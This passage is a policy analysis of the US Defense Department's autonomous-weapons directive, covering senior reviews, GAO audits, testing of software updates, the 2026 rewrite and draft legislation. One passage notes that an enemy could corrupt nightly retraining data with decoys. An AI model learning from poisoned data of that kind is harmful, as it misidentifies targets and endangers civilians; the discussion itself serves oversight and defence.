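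If Perrow is right, the directive can make accidents rarer and smaller but can't eliminate them. Its limits on time and area would then matter more than another layer of approval, because they work even when nobody foresaw the fault. Officials would also need to ask how much damage a single hidden flaw could cause across the whole fleet, and for some weapons the only safe decision would be to refuse approval. The directive tells officials to consider the consequences of failure, but it doesn't cap the number of copies of a weapon that a unit may launch at once.

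High-reliability research leaves more room for safety procedures to succeed, but the directive would have to shape what units do every day. Two approvals in Washington can't provide constant practice, honest reporting of near misses or repeated audits. Ship crews who use their defensive weapons all the time should therefore get the best results, but those weapons are mostly exempt from senior review. The review mainly covers weapons that search for targets without supervision, where high reliability is hardest to achieve.

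*Machine Failing* (2024) argues that both theories start too late, because they look at weapons already in service. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to stop a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error had built up while the computer ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long. Closer contact between programmers and crews could have prevented the failure, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of inevitable accidents.

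On this third view, the directive's first review could be its most valuable part, if future users help to design the weapon. But even that review may come late. The directive requires approval only before formal development, and *Machine Failing* cites a study of military aviation accidents which found that 70 to 90 per cent of decisions relevant to safety are made earlier, in the concept stage.

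The officials who conduct either review also depend on what others tell them about the risk. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 flights, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions after Challenger. Senior reviewers who hear only from a weapon's managers could follow every step of the directive and still approve a weapon that its engineers consider dangerous.

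## Are the rules followed?

Under Directive 3000.09, senior officials can stop a dangerous weapon only if someone sends it to them for review, and apparently no one sent them any weapon in the directive's first ten years. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop. In 2022 Michael Horowitz, the first head of the office that later rewrote the directive, confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the complete review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*.

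A weapon that had received a waiver would not contradict the 2019 statement, because a waiver removes the requirement for a review. But no such waiver has come to light, and the simplest reading of both statements is that no reviews took place.

After the department reissued the directive in January 2023, officials stopped answering the question. According to Human Rights Watch, one official told civil-society groups at a briefing five days later that the department was constantly discussing which weapons might need review, but that he could not comment on individual ones. That August, a Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had started the review process under the new version, but he wasn't sure how much he could say because the matter was "not unclassified". In September a spokesperson again declined to discuss any particular weapon and gave no reason.

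The department gave a total in 2019 without naming a weapon, and an enemy would learn very little from an answer of "none" or "three". Secrecy about particular weapons therefore doesn't explain why the department won't give a total now.

The Congressional Research Service, which briefs members of Congress, has become less definite about whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. It uses the term for weapons that no operator supervises, which excludes the Phalanx gun. In May 2023 it wrote in its primer that the country "does not currently have" such weapons. In the January 2025 version it wrote that the country "is not known to" have them, and in March 2026 that senior officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether it has developed any. The wording might have changed because the country has new weapons, or only because the researchers have become more careful.

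### What the Pentagon must tell Congress

The U.S. Congress has since asked for the missing figures. *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, part of the annual defence act, requires the defence secretary to send the defence committees four lists every year until the end of 2029: the lethal autonomous weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those under review and those not approved. The approvals and waivers must be dated.

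The first report was due on 31 December 2025 and had to cover "all relevant time periods" before then, with the secretary deciding which periods were relevant. If he included the years back to 2012, the report should show whether any weapon has ever passed a senior review.

A year later Congress required faster reporting of waivers. The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of any waiver, describe the weapon, give the reasons and say how long the waiver should last. It also adds legal reviews, and any waivers of them, to the yearly lists. Since the 2023 directive no longer expressly rules out waiving a legal review, Congress evidently wanted to hear of any attempt to do so.

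The public may still learn nothing. The reports must be unclassified, but the department may put details in a classified annex, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. No copy of the first report seems to have become public by early December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that the department didn't send it, because committees can keep unclassified reports to themselves. Navy Times reported that the department removed its weapons-testing reports from public view in the summer, so it is unlikely to post this one voluntarily.

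The lists also omit weapons exempt from senior review, even though these include most of the autonomous weapons that American forces are known to have used. And Section 1066 doesn't define "lethal autonomous weapon system", a term the directive itself avoids, so the department could perhaps leave out a drone that attacks radars by arguing that it isn't meant to kill anyone.

A U.S. Senate bill from June 2026, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, could close the first gap. It would require reports twice a year on autonomous weapons in development or in service, whether or not they needed senior review.

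### Why so few reviews have come to light

Perhaps no weapon needed approval under the directive. This is plausible for the directive's first decade, because research and prototypes need no approval, and the Congressional Research Service knew of no American programme to develop lethal autonomous weapons. It has become less plausible since 2023, when the Defense Department launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said that Replicator's systems were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons, which leaves open whether some of them were. Whether a weapon needs approval also depends on who applies the definition, and Just Security observed in July 2026 that people still can't agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

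Exemptions explain part of the record. Hicks pointed out that the military had used autonomy for decades in Aegis destroyers and Phalanx guns, which defend crewed ships and are therefore exempt from the review. But the exemptions can't cover a drone that searches for vehicles without human supervision.

Developers may also have designed their weapons to avoid the review. A company that wanted to sell the launcher-hunting drone quickly could add a screen on which an operator approves each launcher. The drone would then be semi-autonomous and exempt from review. If the operator has a clear picture and time to study it, the directive has worked even without a review, because the company put a person back into the decision to avoid one. But if she has two seconds and a blurred image, the drone is almost as risky as before and no senior official has looked at it. Kahn recalled that some leaders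 in the department regarded the review as a barrier, but that doesn't show that any team changed a design.

Secret reviews cannot explain the first ten years unless officials were wrong when they said there were none. Secret reviews are a better explanation for the period since 2023, especially given the remark that the process had started. However, officials' refusal to comment is equally consistent with there still having been no reviews.

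The most worrying possibility is that a military service has fielded a weapon without submitting it for a required review. The service that wants the weapon is the first to judge whether the rule applies, and Human Rights Watch has asked for more clarity about who makes that decision. No public evidence shows that a service has skipped a review, but outsiders would probably not know if one had.

Several of these explanations could be true at once, for different weapons. Different records would support each:

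| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Nothing qualified | A full list of programmes since 2012, with no new autonomous weapon past the prototype stage |
| Exemptions covered everything | Written reasons for each exemption that match how units use the weapon |
| Developers designed around the review | Design records in which a team removes an autonomous mode, or adds an approval step, to avoid review |
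| Reviews are secret | Approval dates in a classified annex |
| A service skipped the review | A fielded weapon that selects its own targets, with no approval, exemption or waiver on file |

The yearly reports to Congress could confirm that secret reviews took place, but they are a poor way to find skipped reviews. They list the weapons that the department recognises as needing review, so they would omit a weapon that a service has wrongly classed as semi-autonomous. According to Scharre (2023), the working group advises on whether a weapon needs approval, so its files should show which services asked and what it told them.

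An auditor with a security clearance could go further by sampling weapons, examining what their software can do and asking for the paperwork. Such an audit would need far fewer cases than a reliability test. If 30 randomly chosen weapons all had their papers in order, the auditor could rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, a rate of skipped reviews above about 10 per cent.

### Ten projects and six tenets

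The best recent audit of compliance concerns a separate and weaker set of rules. In May 2021 the deputy defense secretary issued a memo setting out six "tenets" of Responsible AI, the Defense Department's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The tenets cover governance, troops' trust in the systems they use, the systems' life cycle, their requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and staff training.

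Alissa Czyz, who directed the audit, said in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that the tenets come from a memo and "it's not a department instruction". Directive 3000.09 is a formal policy with its own requirements. It incorporates the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, but not the tenets that build on them. A project can therefore neglect a tenet without breaching the directive, and a weapon could satisfy all six tenets without having had its senior review.

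GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined how ten parts of the department applied the tenets. They included the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that summarises the audit. One official from each answered questions about a single AI project. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, software that carries out tasks in several steps by itself. NPR and EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) give the main results:

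| Subject | Answers from the ten officials |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | Six had identified some, four had not |
| Requirements aligned with the tenets | Four said they were not |
| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it, three did not know |
| Oversight bodies in official guidance | Nine had set them up or begun to |
| Oversight activities in official guidance | Seven had taken steps towards them |

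All AI used in military operations carries some risk, so the teams in the first row that identified risks have probably done their job. The four that found none are more worrying, unless their projects had barely begun.

Czyz told NPR that some of the projects were at an early stage, which could also excuse some of the officials who didn't know about monitoring. That excuse would be weak shortly before fielding, because the officials in a senior review must then confirm that monitoring is in place. The answer on requirements is harder to interpret, because engineers may follow the tenets even if a requirements document omits them, or ignore them even if it mentions all six.

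For three of the ten Pentagon AI projects GAO examined, an official couldn't say whether anyone would monitor the system. This shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The department had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and GAO cautions that its ten cases do not represent them. Even if GAO had drawn the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

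The officials were also describing their own projects to an auditor, so they had a reason to make their answers sound good. Some of the projects process surveillance data or support decisions, so the directive may not apply to them.

GAO's findings about the department's central office don't depend on the sample. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office had filled three of its ten authorised posts in responsible AI by February 2026. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. The council where parts of the department discuss responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still has no charter setting out what it does or how often it meets. The department's 2022 plan for putting the tenets into practice has 64 pieces of work, and 29 were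 unfinished in April 2026.

Bot Mutiny reports that officials from four parts of the department said they ran into problems during the lapse that collaboration would have helped to solve. The Air Force, for example, was designing its own oversight and had trouble finding out what others did. In the survey, the Marine Corps reported that the department's responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where much work on weapons presumably takes place. The Air Force said it could not see the data and algorithms behind companies' proprietary models, an obstacle that testers also face.

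GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after publication.

A repeat of the survey might be hard to compare with this one because the standard for Responsible AI has changed. The officials answered between June and August 2025. In January 2026 the defense secretary issued a new AI strategy, under which Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Future projects could therefore score better on "responsible AI" even if nobody monitors them more closely.

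### Mistakes that nobody has to record

An earlier GAO audit, *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026), examined 13 AI purchases by four federal agencies, including four by the Defense Department. None of the agencies was systematically collecting lessons from such purchases. Officials explained that their agencies' policies did not require it, although the White House budget office had said that agencies should share what they learn.

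No departmental rule told the buyers to write anything down, so this is a failure of coverage more than of compliance. It can still lead to repeated mistakes. Suppose the Army buys target-recognition software and discovers too late that the contract doesn't give its testers access to the training data. If nobody records this, the Navy may sign the same kind of contract a year later. GAO gives contract terms on data rights and testing as examples of what agencies could learn from one another. All four agencies agreed to change their policies.

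The audit covered all kinds of AI, and its 13 cases are no more representative than the ten in October. But it shows that outside auditors can access the relevant records. Unlike most federal agencies, the Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory of its AI projects, so GAO chose its four military cases from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities, with the department's help. Congress could ask GAO to check senior reviews in a similar way, preferably with a sample the auditors choose themselves.

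### Compliance in other countries

Even less is publicly known about compliance elsewhere. In November 2024 Britain's Ministry of Defence published Joint Service Publication 936, its rules for dependable AI in defence. They cover all the ministry's AI, not just weapons, and require its main organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI. That requirement is easier to check than the American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", because an organisation either has such an officer or doesn't. But an appointment would not show whether the officer had ever delayed a project. To judge that, outsiders would need to know how many projects the officers had examined and how many they had sent back.

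Australia's planned trial of its additional legal review for autonomous weapons should have ended by early 2026. The trial's most useful result would be a count of the weapons that reviewers restricted or rejected. Without that count, outsiders know that the procedure is demanding but not whether it has ever changed a weapon.

The American record may look worse than the British or Australian one partly because American auditors have questioned officials and published the answers. It is a bad sign that three American officials don't know whether anyone will monitor their systems, but the countries can't be compared fairly until British and Australian officials are asked the same question.

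## Can reviews keep up with rushed fielding and constant software updates?

A review approves one version of a weapon, but the version in the field may soon differ. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100, testers must fly the launcher-hunting drone 299 times without a failure, which takes about 37 days at eight flights a day. If engineers issue new software every two weeks, they will release two updates before the testers finish.

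Software companies commonly update their products every two weeks. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describe in-house teams that work in "sprints" of a week or two and give users the results at once. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants drones to change even faster, and his July 2025 memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), calls for "nightly model retraining". The department's testing manual, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), warns that the same training data can produce different models on different runs, so retraining can change a model's behaviour even without new data.

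Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the Pentagon's first AI chief, has said the department "is not well postured yet" to test software that needs continuous updating, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*.

### Four ways to handle an update

If an army sent every update back through the full senior review, officials would probably end up signing most of them unread. With ten models of drone, each updated every two weeks, three senior officials would face 260 decisions a year, or about one every working day. Urgent corrections would also have to wait for review, while units either grounded their drones or kept flying a version with a known fault.

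The directive avoids this by requiring a new senior review only when a modified weapon differs "substantially" from the approved one. But small changes can add up. Suppose an update raises the chance of mistaking a civilian vehicle for a launcher from 1 in 200 to 1 in 190. That change is too small to count as substantial, but 26 updates in a year that each raised the chance by the same proportion would bring it to 1 in 53. Testers can catch this drift by comparing each new version with the approved version instead of the previous one.

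Regression tests are a quicker check. Engineers rerun a fixed set of tests after every change to make sure whatever worked before still works. A computer can show the drone's software thousands of stored pictures overnight. But the set contains only situations somebody has already thought of, so it won't include a decoy the enemy introduced last week. Developers who see the score every night may also gradually fit the software to that set. The manual addresses both problems with a separate set of test data that developers never see and that testers must keep enlarging. Somebody therefore has to collect and label new pictures for as long as the weapon is in service.

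Officials could also approve a range of changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration does this for some medical devices, whose makers can submit a plan for future changes with the original application. For the drone, officials might let engineers retrain the software on new pictures of the two approved launcher models, provided its error rates stay below set limits. Adding a third model or extending the flight time would need a new approval. The directive leaves room for this, because its test is whether a change falls outside "the scope of what was previously approved". The method takes more work at the start, and an update can stay within every limit but worsen something that nobody thought to limit.

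Continuous monitoring means collecting data from weapons in service and stopping them if their performance declines. The directive already requires monitoring, although three of the ten officials in GAO's October audit didn't know whether to expect it for their projects. Monitoring can reveal faults that no test covered, but often only after a drone has attacked the wrong target. Monitoring also requires the army to find out what the drone hit. A drone that crashes into its target destroys its own recordings, and jamming may have already cut the link needed to transmit them.

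### A better average and a worse drone

Suppose enemy crews start hiding their launchers under tarpaulins. Engineers retrain the drone's software on pictures of covered launchers, then run a regression test with 10,000 pictures. All the figures here are invented:

| Vehicle in the picture | Pictures | Errors before update | Errors after update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 5,000 | 500 | 200 |
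| Ordinary civilian lorry | 4,800 | 24 | 12 |
| Civilian water tanker | 200 | 1 | 20 |
| All | 10,000 | 525 | 232 |

Overall accuracy rises from 94.8 to 97.7 per cent. The drone finds more launchers and mistakes fewer lorries for them. But a water tanker looks rather like a launcher under a tarpaulin, and the software now mistakes one tanker in ten for a launcher, up from one in 200.

The harm depends on the traffic. If the drone passes 400 ordinary lorries and 100 water tankers in 250 desert flights, the old version would make 2.5 mistakes on average and the new one 11. The lawyer approved the drone for this desert because it mistook only one civilian vehicle in 200, and the new version mistakes about one in 45.

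Engineers could notice the problem by looking at each type of vehicle separately, but if the set contained only 20 tankers, there would be a 12 per cent chance that the new version got them all right. Rejecting every update that seems to do worse on any type of vehicle isn't practical. If the set had 40 types, and each comparison had a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, a harmless update would fail at least one of them 87 per cent of the time. Testers have to decide which errors matter most and collect enough pictures to measure those well.

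If the army instead relied on monitoring and grounded the drones after the third mistaken attack, it would ground them after about 68 flights on average. At ten flights a day, that would take about a week. With nightly retraining, investigators would have to work out which of seven versions had caused each attack.

### Adaptation in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the main reason armies want faster updates. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a congressional subcommittee about Excalibur, an American artillery shell guided by satellite signals. He said it hit its targets about 70 per cent of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6 per cent of the time six weeks later, because Russia had adapted its jamming. A six-week review could have approved a shell that rarely hit its targets by the time the review ended.

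Patt's figures show how fast an enemy can adapt, but not how often Ukraine updates its own software. Public accounts often describe updates weeks apart, but they rest mainly on interviews with manufacturers and commanders, who have reason to stress their speed. Russia's V2U, which can work despite jamming, shows that Russia is also under pressure to adapt.

Even the Pentagon's independent test office accepted the need for speed. In a keynote talk, DOT&E (2024) predicted that the side able to improve its software "most rapidly & reliably" would have the advantage in future wars. There is much more public evidence from Ukraine about how quickly software is improved than about how reliably.

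### American decisions that favour speed

None of the decisions below formally changes the senior review, although President Trump has separately ordered a new version of the directive. Most of them change the checks around it:

| Decision | Review step it changes |
|---|---|
| Replicator, August 2023 | None |
| Drone memorandum, July 2025 | Safety checks before fielding small drones, and approval of updates |
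| AI strategy, January 2026 | Potentially any check that no statute requires |
| Drone portfolio manager, June 2026 | Who sets safety standards and oversees operational tests |
| Software procedures, September 2026 | When testing happens and what counts as evidence |
| Counter-drone guidance, September and November 2026 | Weapon safety reviews and the handling of legal reviews |
| Autonomous Warfare Command, planned for 2027 | None so far |

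Replicator, the plan to field thousands of cheap drones within two years, set a deadline but did not change the rules. Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that people expected the plan to force early decisions on which AI was trustworthy enough for weapons. Even with the rules unchanged, a deadline can weaken a review if officials feel they have no time to refuse approval.

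The July 2025 memorandum exempts drones weighing up to 55 pounds, with few exceptions, from airworthiness rules and from "material release", the check that equipment is safe and ready to issue. The boards that decide whether a small drone may carry a weapon must answer within 30 days. Colonels can buy and test drones, but they can test autonomous ones only if the models are non-lethal and the setting is controlled.

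Under the same memorandum, units should be able to update a drone's software within hours, after an automated cybersecurity check and a commander's quick approval. The cybersecurity check looks for ways to break into the software, so it wouldn't detect the drone's new tendency to attack water tankers. The directive still requires testers to examine changes to a fielded weapon, but the memorandum's update procedure includes no test of target recognition.

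In the January 2026 AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Statute requires operational testing of major weapons, but the senior review is only department policy. The board might therefore be able to waive the review, even though the directive reserves that power for the deputy secretary. There is no public sign that the board has tried.

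Hegseth also wants the newest commercial AI models in use within 30 days of their public release, although testers still have no approved procedure for generative AI. That gap would matter more if the directive were extended to programs that direct weapons, as CSIS recommends, because each new model could then raise the question of whether it needs another senior review. A recent order gives the military more control over updates. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), companies need prior approval to modify any AI system that American troops depend on.

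In June 2026 Hegseth put most drone programmes under one manager. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) gives this official the power to direct purchases, set safety certification standards, oversee operational tests and decide when a drone is ready for mass production. The manager can also halt the fielding of a drone, which could help if a dangerous fault appears in thousands of copies. But the same official must also deliver drones quickly. The submarine programme SUBSAFE instead gives schedules, technical standards and audits to separate offices, so that nobody has to choose between meeting a deadline and reporting a fault.

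The September 2026 software procedures come closest to a workable system for updates. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) tells developers to treat testing as a continuous activity rather than a "final gate", and tells operational testers to accept automated results if they are realistic enough. It also requires a person to approve AI-written changes to safety-critical functions. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) notes that teams must check an AI system against performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring it afterwards. However, each part of the department defines its own benchmarks, so the water-tanker update would pass if a team chose overall accuracy.

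Many of the weapons covered by the counter-drone guidance defend occupied bases. Those that meet the directive's conditions are exempt from senior review, so safety and legal reviews are among the main checks left. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that a task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments for safety reviews, which should spare reviewers from repeating work. Hegseth also wants the military to approve tested systems to run on its networks in days or weeks instead of months.

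Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the November version requires officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". Her report mentions no matching duty to record the risk of approving an unsafe weapon. The guidance keeps legal reviews, but it routes completed ones through the task force's legal adviser and no longer names a lawyer to help coordinate a fielding review.

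An outside check on this work may have narrowed. In April 2026 the department's inspector general announced an evaluation of how the services were following the task force's policies on testing, buying and using counter-drone weapons. In June the office changed the evaluation's objective and retitled it the Department of War's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026).

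The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would bring the military's scattered drone work under one headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its first operations and a plan to ask Congress for buying powers like those of a military service. The directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies responsible for designing and testing weapons safely, but not other combatant commands. If the new command develops its own drones, the directive will need to give it the same responsibility.

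### Delay also costs lives

Supporters of speed have a serious argument, because people die while a useful weapon awaits approval. Suppose the launcher-hunting drone would save five lives a week, and another round of tests would take 12 weeks. Sixty people would die because of the delay. If the tests had a one-in-five chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people, they would save only 20 lives on average, so the army should field the drone now. In his AI strategy, Hegseth made the general claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

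The Patriot failed to stop an incoming missile at Dhahran in 1991, and the correction for its timing error arrived the day after the missile struck. This is good evidence that slow updates can kill. It supports quickly fixing known faults in weapons already in service, but it is weaker evidence on whether to field a new weapon early.

Some delays also do little for safety. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders military to ‘unleash’ use of small drones in new memo* (2025) reports that soldiers had hesitated to fly small drones because losing one could lead to a missing-property investigation. Hegseth's memorandum reclassified these drones as consumable. Soldiers who fly more will probably learn more about how their drones fail, so this change may well improve safety.

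Armies also learn things in combat that they can't learn from tests, because no test range has an enemy who is trying to survive. Excalibur's decline, for example, would have been hard to predict from peacetime trials. An army that waits for perfect evidence before fielding a weapon may be testing it against jammers that are already out of date.

### Who carries the risk

Fielding a weapon early exposes the troops who use it and the people near its targets to risks that testing would have found. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains that when nobody controls a machine continuously, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, developer and tester. If testers have less time, the user can't easily make up for the lost testing.

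The calculation above also depends on the circumstances. If a unit isn't fighting, 12 weeks of tests may lead to no deaths. If the hidden fault could kill 400 people instead of 100, the tests would save 80 lives on average and be worth the wait even in war. The calculation also adds up everyone's lives, although soldiers gain most of the benefit and civilians, who had no say, may bear much of the risk.

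Lessons from combat can also be misleading, as the US Army's overconfidence in the Patriot after the 1991 Gulf War showed. Crews notice when a weapon misses an enemy missile, but they may never learn that a drone far behind the lines hit a water tanker by mistake.

Nightly retraining could make this worse. If the drone's log records the burning tanker as a destroyed launcher and nobody checks, the next day's training data will include the tanker as an example of a launcher. An enemy who understood the process could also corrupt that data with decoys. Engineers would need people to confirm what each drone hit before using its pictures, and a nightly schedule leaves little time for that.

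*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group ARI, argues that Congress should require a minimum of human involvement in lethal attacks, partly because unreliable autonomy would also make the military less effective. That is a fair point against treating safety and speed as opposites. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which is in charge of counter-drone work, makes a similar claim in *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* (2026). It asserts that its first six months showed that "speed and accountability can coexist", though it is judging its own work.

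Armies could remove part of the conflict by matching the review to what an update changes. Excalibur needed a better defence against jamming. Similarly, a change to a drone's radio or navigation can often go out quickly without altering what the drone recognises as a target. Separate software modules, which both the AI strategy and the September procedures call for, make that easier, although testers would still have to check that the modules don't affect one another. A change to target recognition should go through a slower process, with results for each type of vehicle, test flights and a small first release. The U.S. Army's *The Safe Advantage* gives developers a practical reason to start those checks early, because the Army may have to restrict how soldiers use an update if testers find a software hazard late.

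## Can a directive hold when leaders want to change it?

A directive is an order from the Defense Department's leaders to everyone below them. Officials who ignore it can face discipline, but the defense secretary and his deputy can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. Nobody outside the department has a right to enforce it, so if a drone that never got its required senior review killed a family by mistake, the family's surviving relatives could not ask a court to apply the directive.

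A statute, a treaty or a supplier's contract could also limit what American forces do with autonomous weapons:

| Rule | Who can change it | Whom it binds | Who can act on a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | The defense secretary or his deputy | The department | The department's own leaders |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both houses without him | The whole government | Congress, through hearings and funding, and sometimes the courts |
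| Treaty | Its members together, though each can usually leave after giving notice | States that join | Other members, by protest, retaliation or agreed inspections |
| Supplier's contract | The supplier and the department | Those two parties | Either party, by suing or ending the contract |

American courts seldom rule on how the military chooses and uses its weapons, so even a statute would depend mostly on Congress to enforce it.

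The directive has been in force for 14 years, under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden and then Trump again, despite its weak legal position. According to Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, the 2012 version had a ten-year term, and the department chose to update the policy when that ran out. Human Rights Watch, which considers the 2023 version inadequate, says it did not radically change the original. But no president ordered a rewrite in those years, so this history provides little evidence about whether the policy can survive one.

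### The 2026 rewrite

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also cancelled President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, which had lasted less than two years.

Trump's instructions require agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also require the AI they adopt to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". If this standard applies to every weapon in flight, it could rule out a missile that nobody can overrule after launch, which Horowitz thinks the current directive allows. But the standard might require only that the army can ground the remaining missiles after one goes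 wrong, if it applies to the fleet as a whole.

The memorandum mentions neither the senior review nor human judgement over the use of force. The department could therefore keep, strengthen or drop either one and still claim to have followed the president's order. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, so part of the new policy may stay secret.

Early reactions differed. ARI, the group that wants Congress to require human involvement in lethal attacks, welcomed the order. ARI's president, Brad Carson, called updated guidance on autonomous weapons one of several "key actions" (quoted in Rocco, *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*). The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the update could radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare.

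A week after the order, Senator Gallego (2026) sent Defense Secretary Hegseth six questions and asked for answers by 26 June. He asked about the safeguards against friendly fire and whether the department had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. He also asked whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone office, had staff to analyse civilian harm. Gallego had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him the following week. The deadline had not yet passed, but a single senator can't compel an answer.

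By early December, three months after the deadline, no new version was public. Officials might be working carefully, they might disagree, or they might have finished a text without releasing it.

Outsiders can't force the department to finish, because a clause at the end of the memorandum states that it creates no right anyone can enforce against the government in court. That clause also applies to the promise that military AI will be reliable and controllable.

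### The Senate's draft law

Congress could limit the department's freedom by putting the directive's rules into a statute. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee included such rules in its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. Liang reports that autonomous weapons and military AI systems would have to:

- let human operators supervise them, and step in or end what they are doing;
- have fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control;
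- give their controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic behind their selection of targets.

The draft would also write the existing senior review into law and set criteria for verification, validation and testing. It would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. A new incident repository would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If the launcher-hunting drone began an attack on a water tanker and broke off at the last moment, the army would have to record it even though nobody was hurt. According to NOTUS, the department would have to report incidents to Congress and share details of its AI safety tests.

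These rules have support in both parties. They largely follow a bill by two Democratic senators, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

The draft seems stricter than the directive on one point, because the directive requires a way to step in only for operator-supervised weapons. Once jamming cuts the launcher-hunting drone's radio link, nobody can supervise it or take manual control. Read literally, the draft could forbid the drone. The committee probably didn't intend that, but the department's lawyers would have to find an interpretation that allowed the drone.

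The draft is less exact about human judgement. It repeats the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but, as NOTUS points out, doesn't spell out what that judgement would look like. An inspector could at least check the required controls and records.

A separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would cover more systems. It would apply to programs that recommend targets for lethal attacks, which the directive seems not to cover, and to operator-supervised weapons such as the Phalanx, which are mostly exempt from senior review. A senior official would have to confirm in writing that the department had tested the system realistically, documented its known limitations and failure modes, and arranged for it to keep logs.

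The bill would require the department to notify Congress 15 days before it first used a new category of autonomous weapons, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. But the requirement applies to categories, so the department might not have to report a second model of drone. The bill also requires approval from only one official, while the directive requires three in each round.

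None of this is law yet. In mid-June the committee's draft had not reached the Senate floor. The defence bill was still unfinished on 3 December, when the Washington Sun reported that Congress was weighing chip export controls for it. The House writes its own version, and both chambers must pass the same text before it goes to the president. It is unclear whether the committee's rules on autonomous weapons will survive that process.

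### When a supplier refuses

A company that sells AI to the military can set limits in its contract. Anthropic had safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States.

Early in 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, so a lawful use could include putting a model inside one. Anthropic refused to change its contract. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

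Trump's June memorandum turned the department's position in that dispute into general policy. Agencies must make sure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American troops depend on. They must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

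The government has a reasonable case. Troops could die if a company switched off their software during a battle, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Anthropic's case is that a developer may know better than its customer what the software can't do safely.

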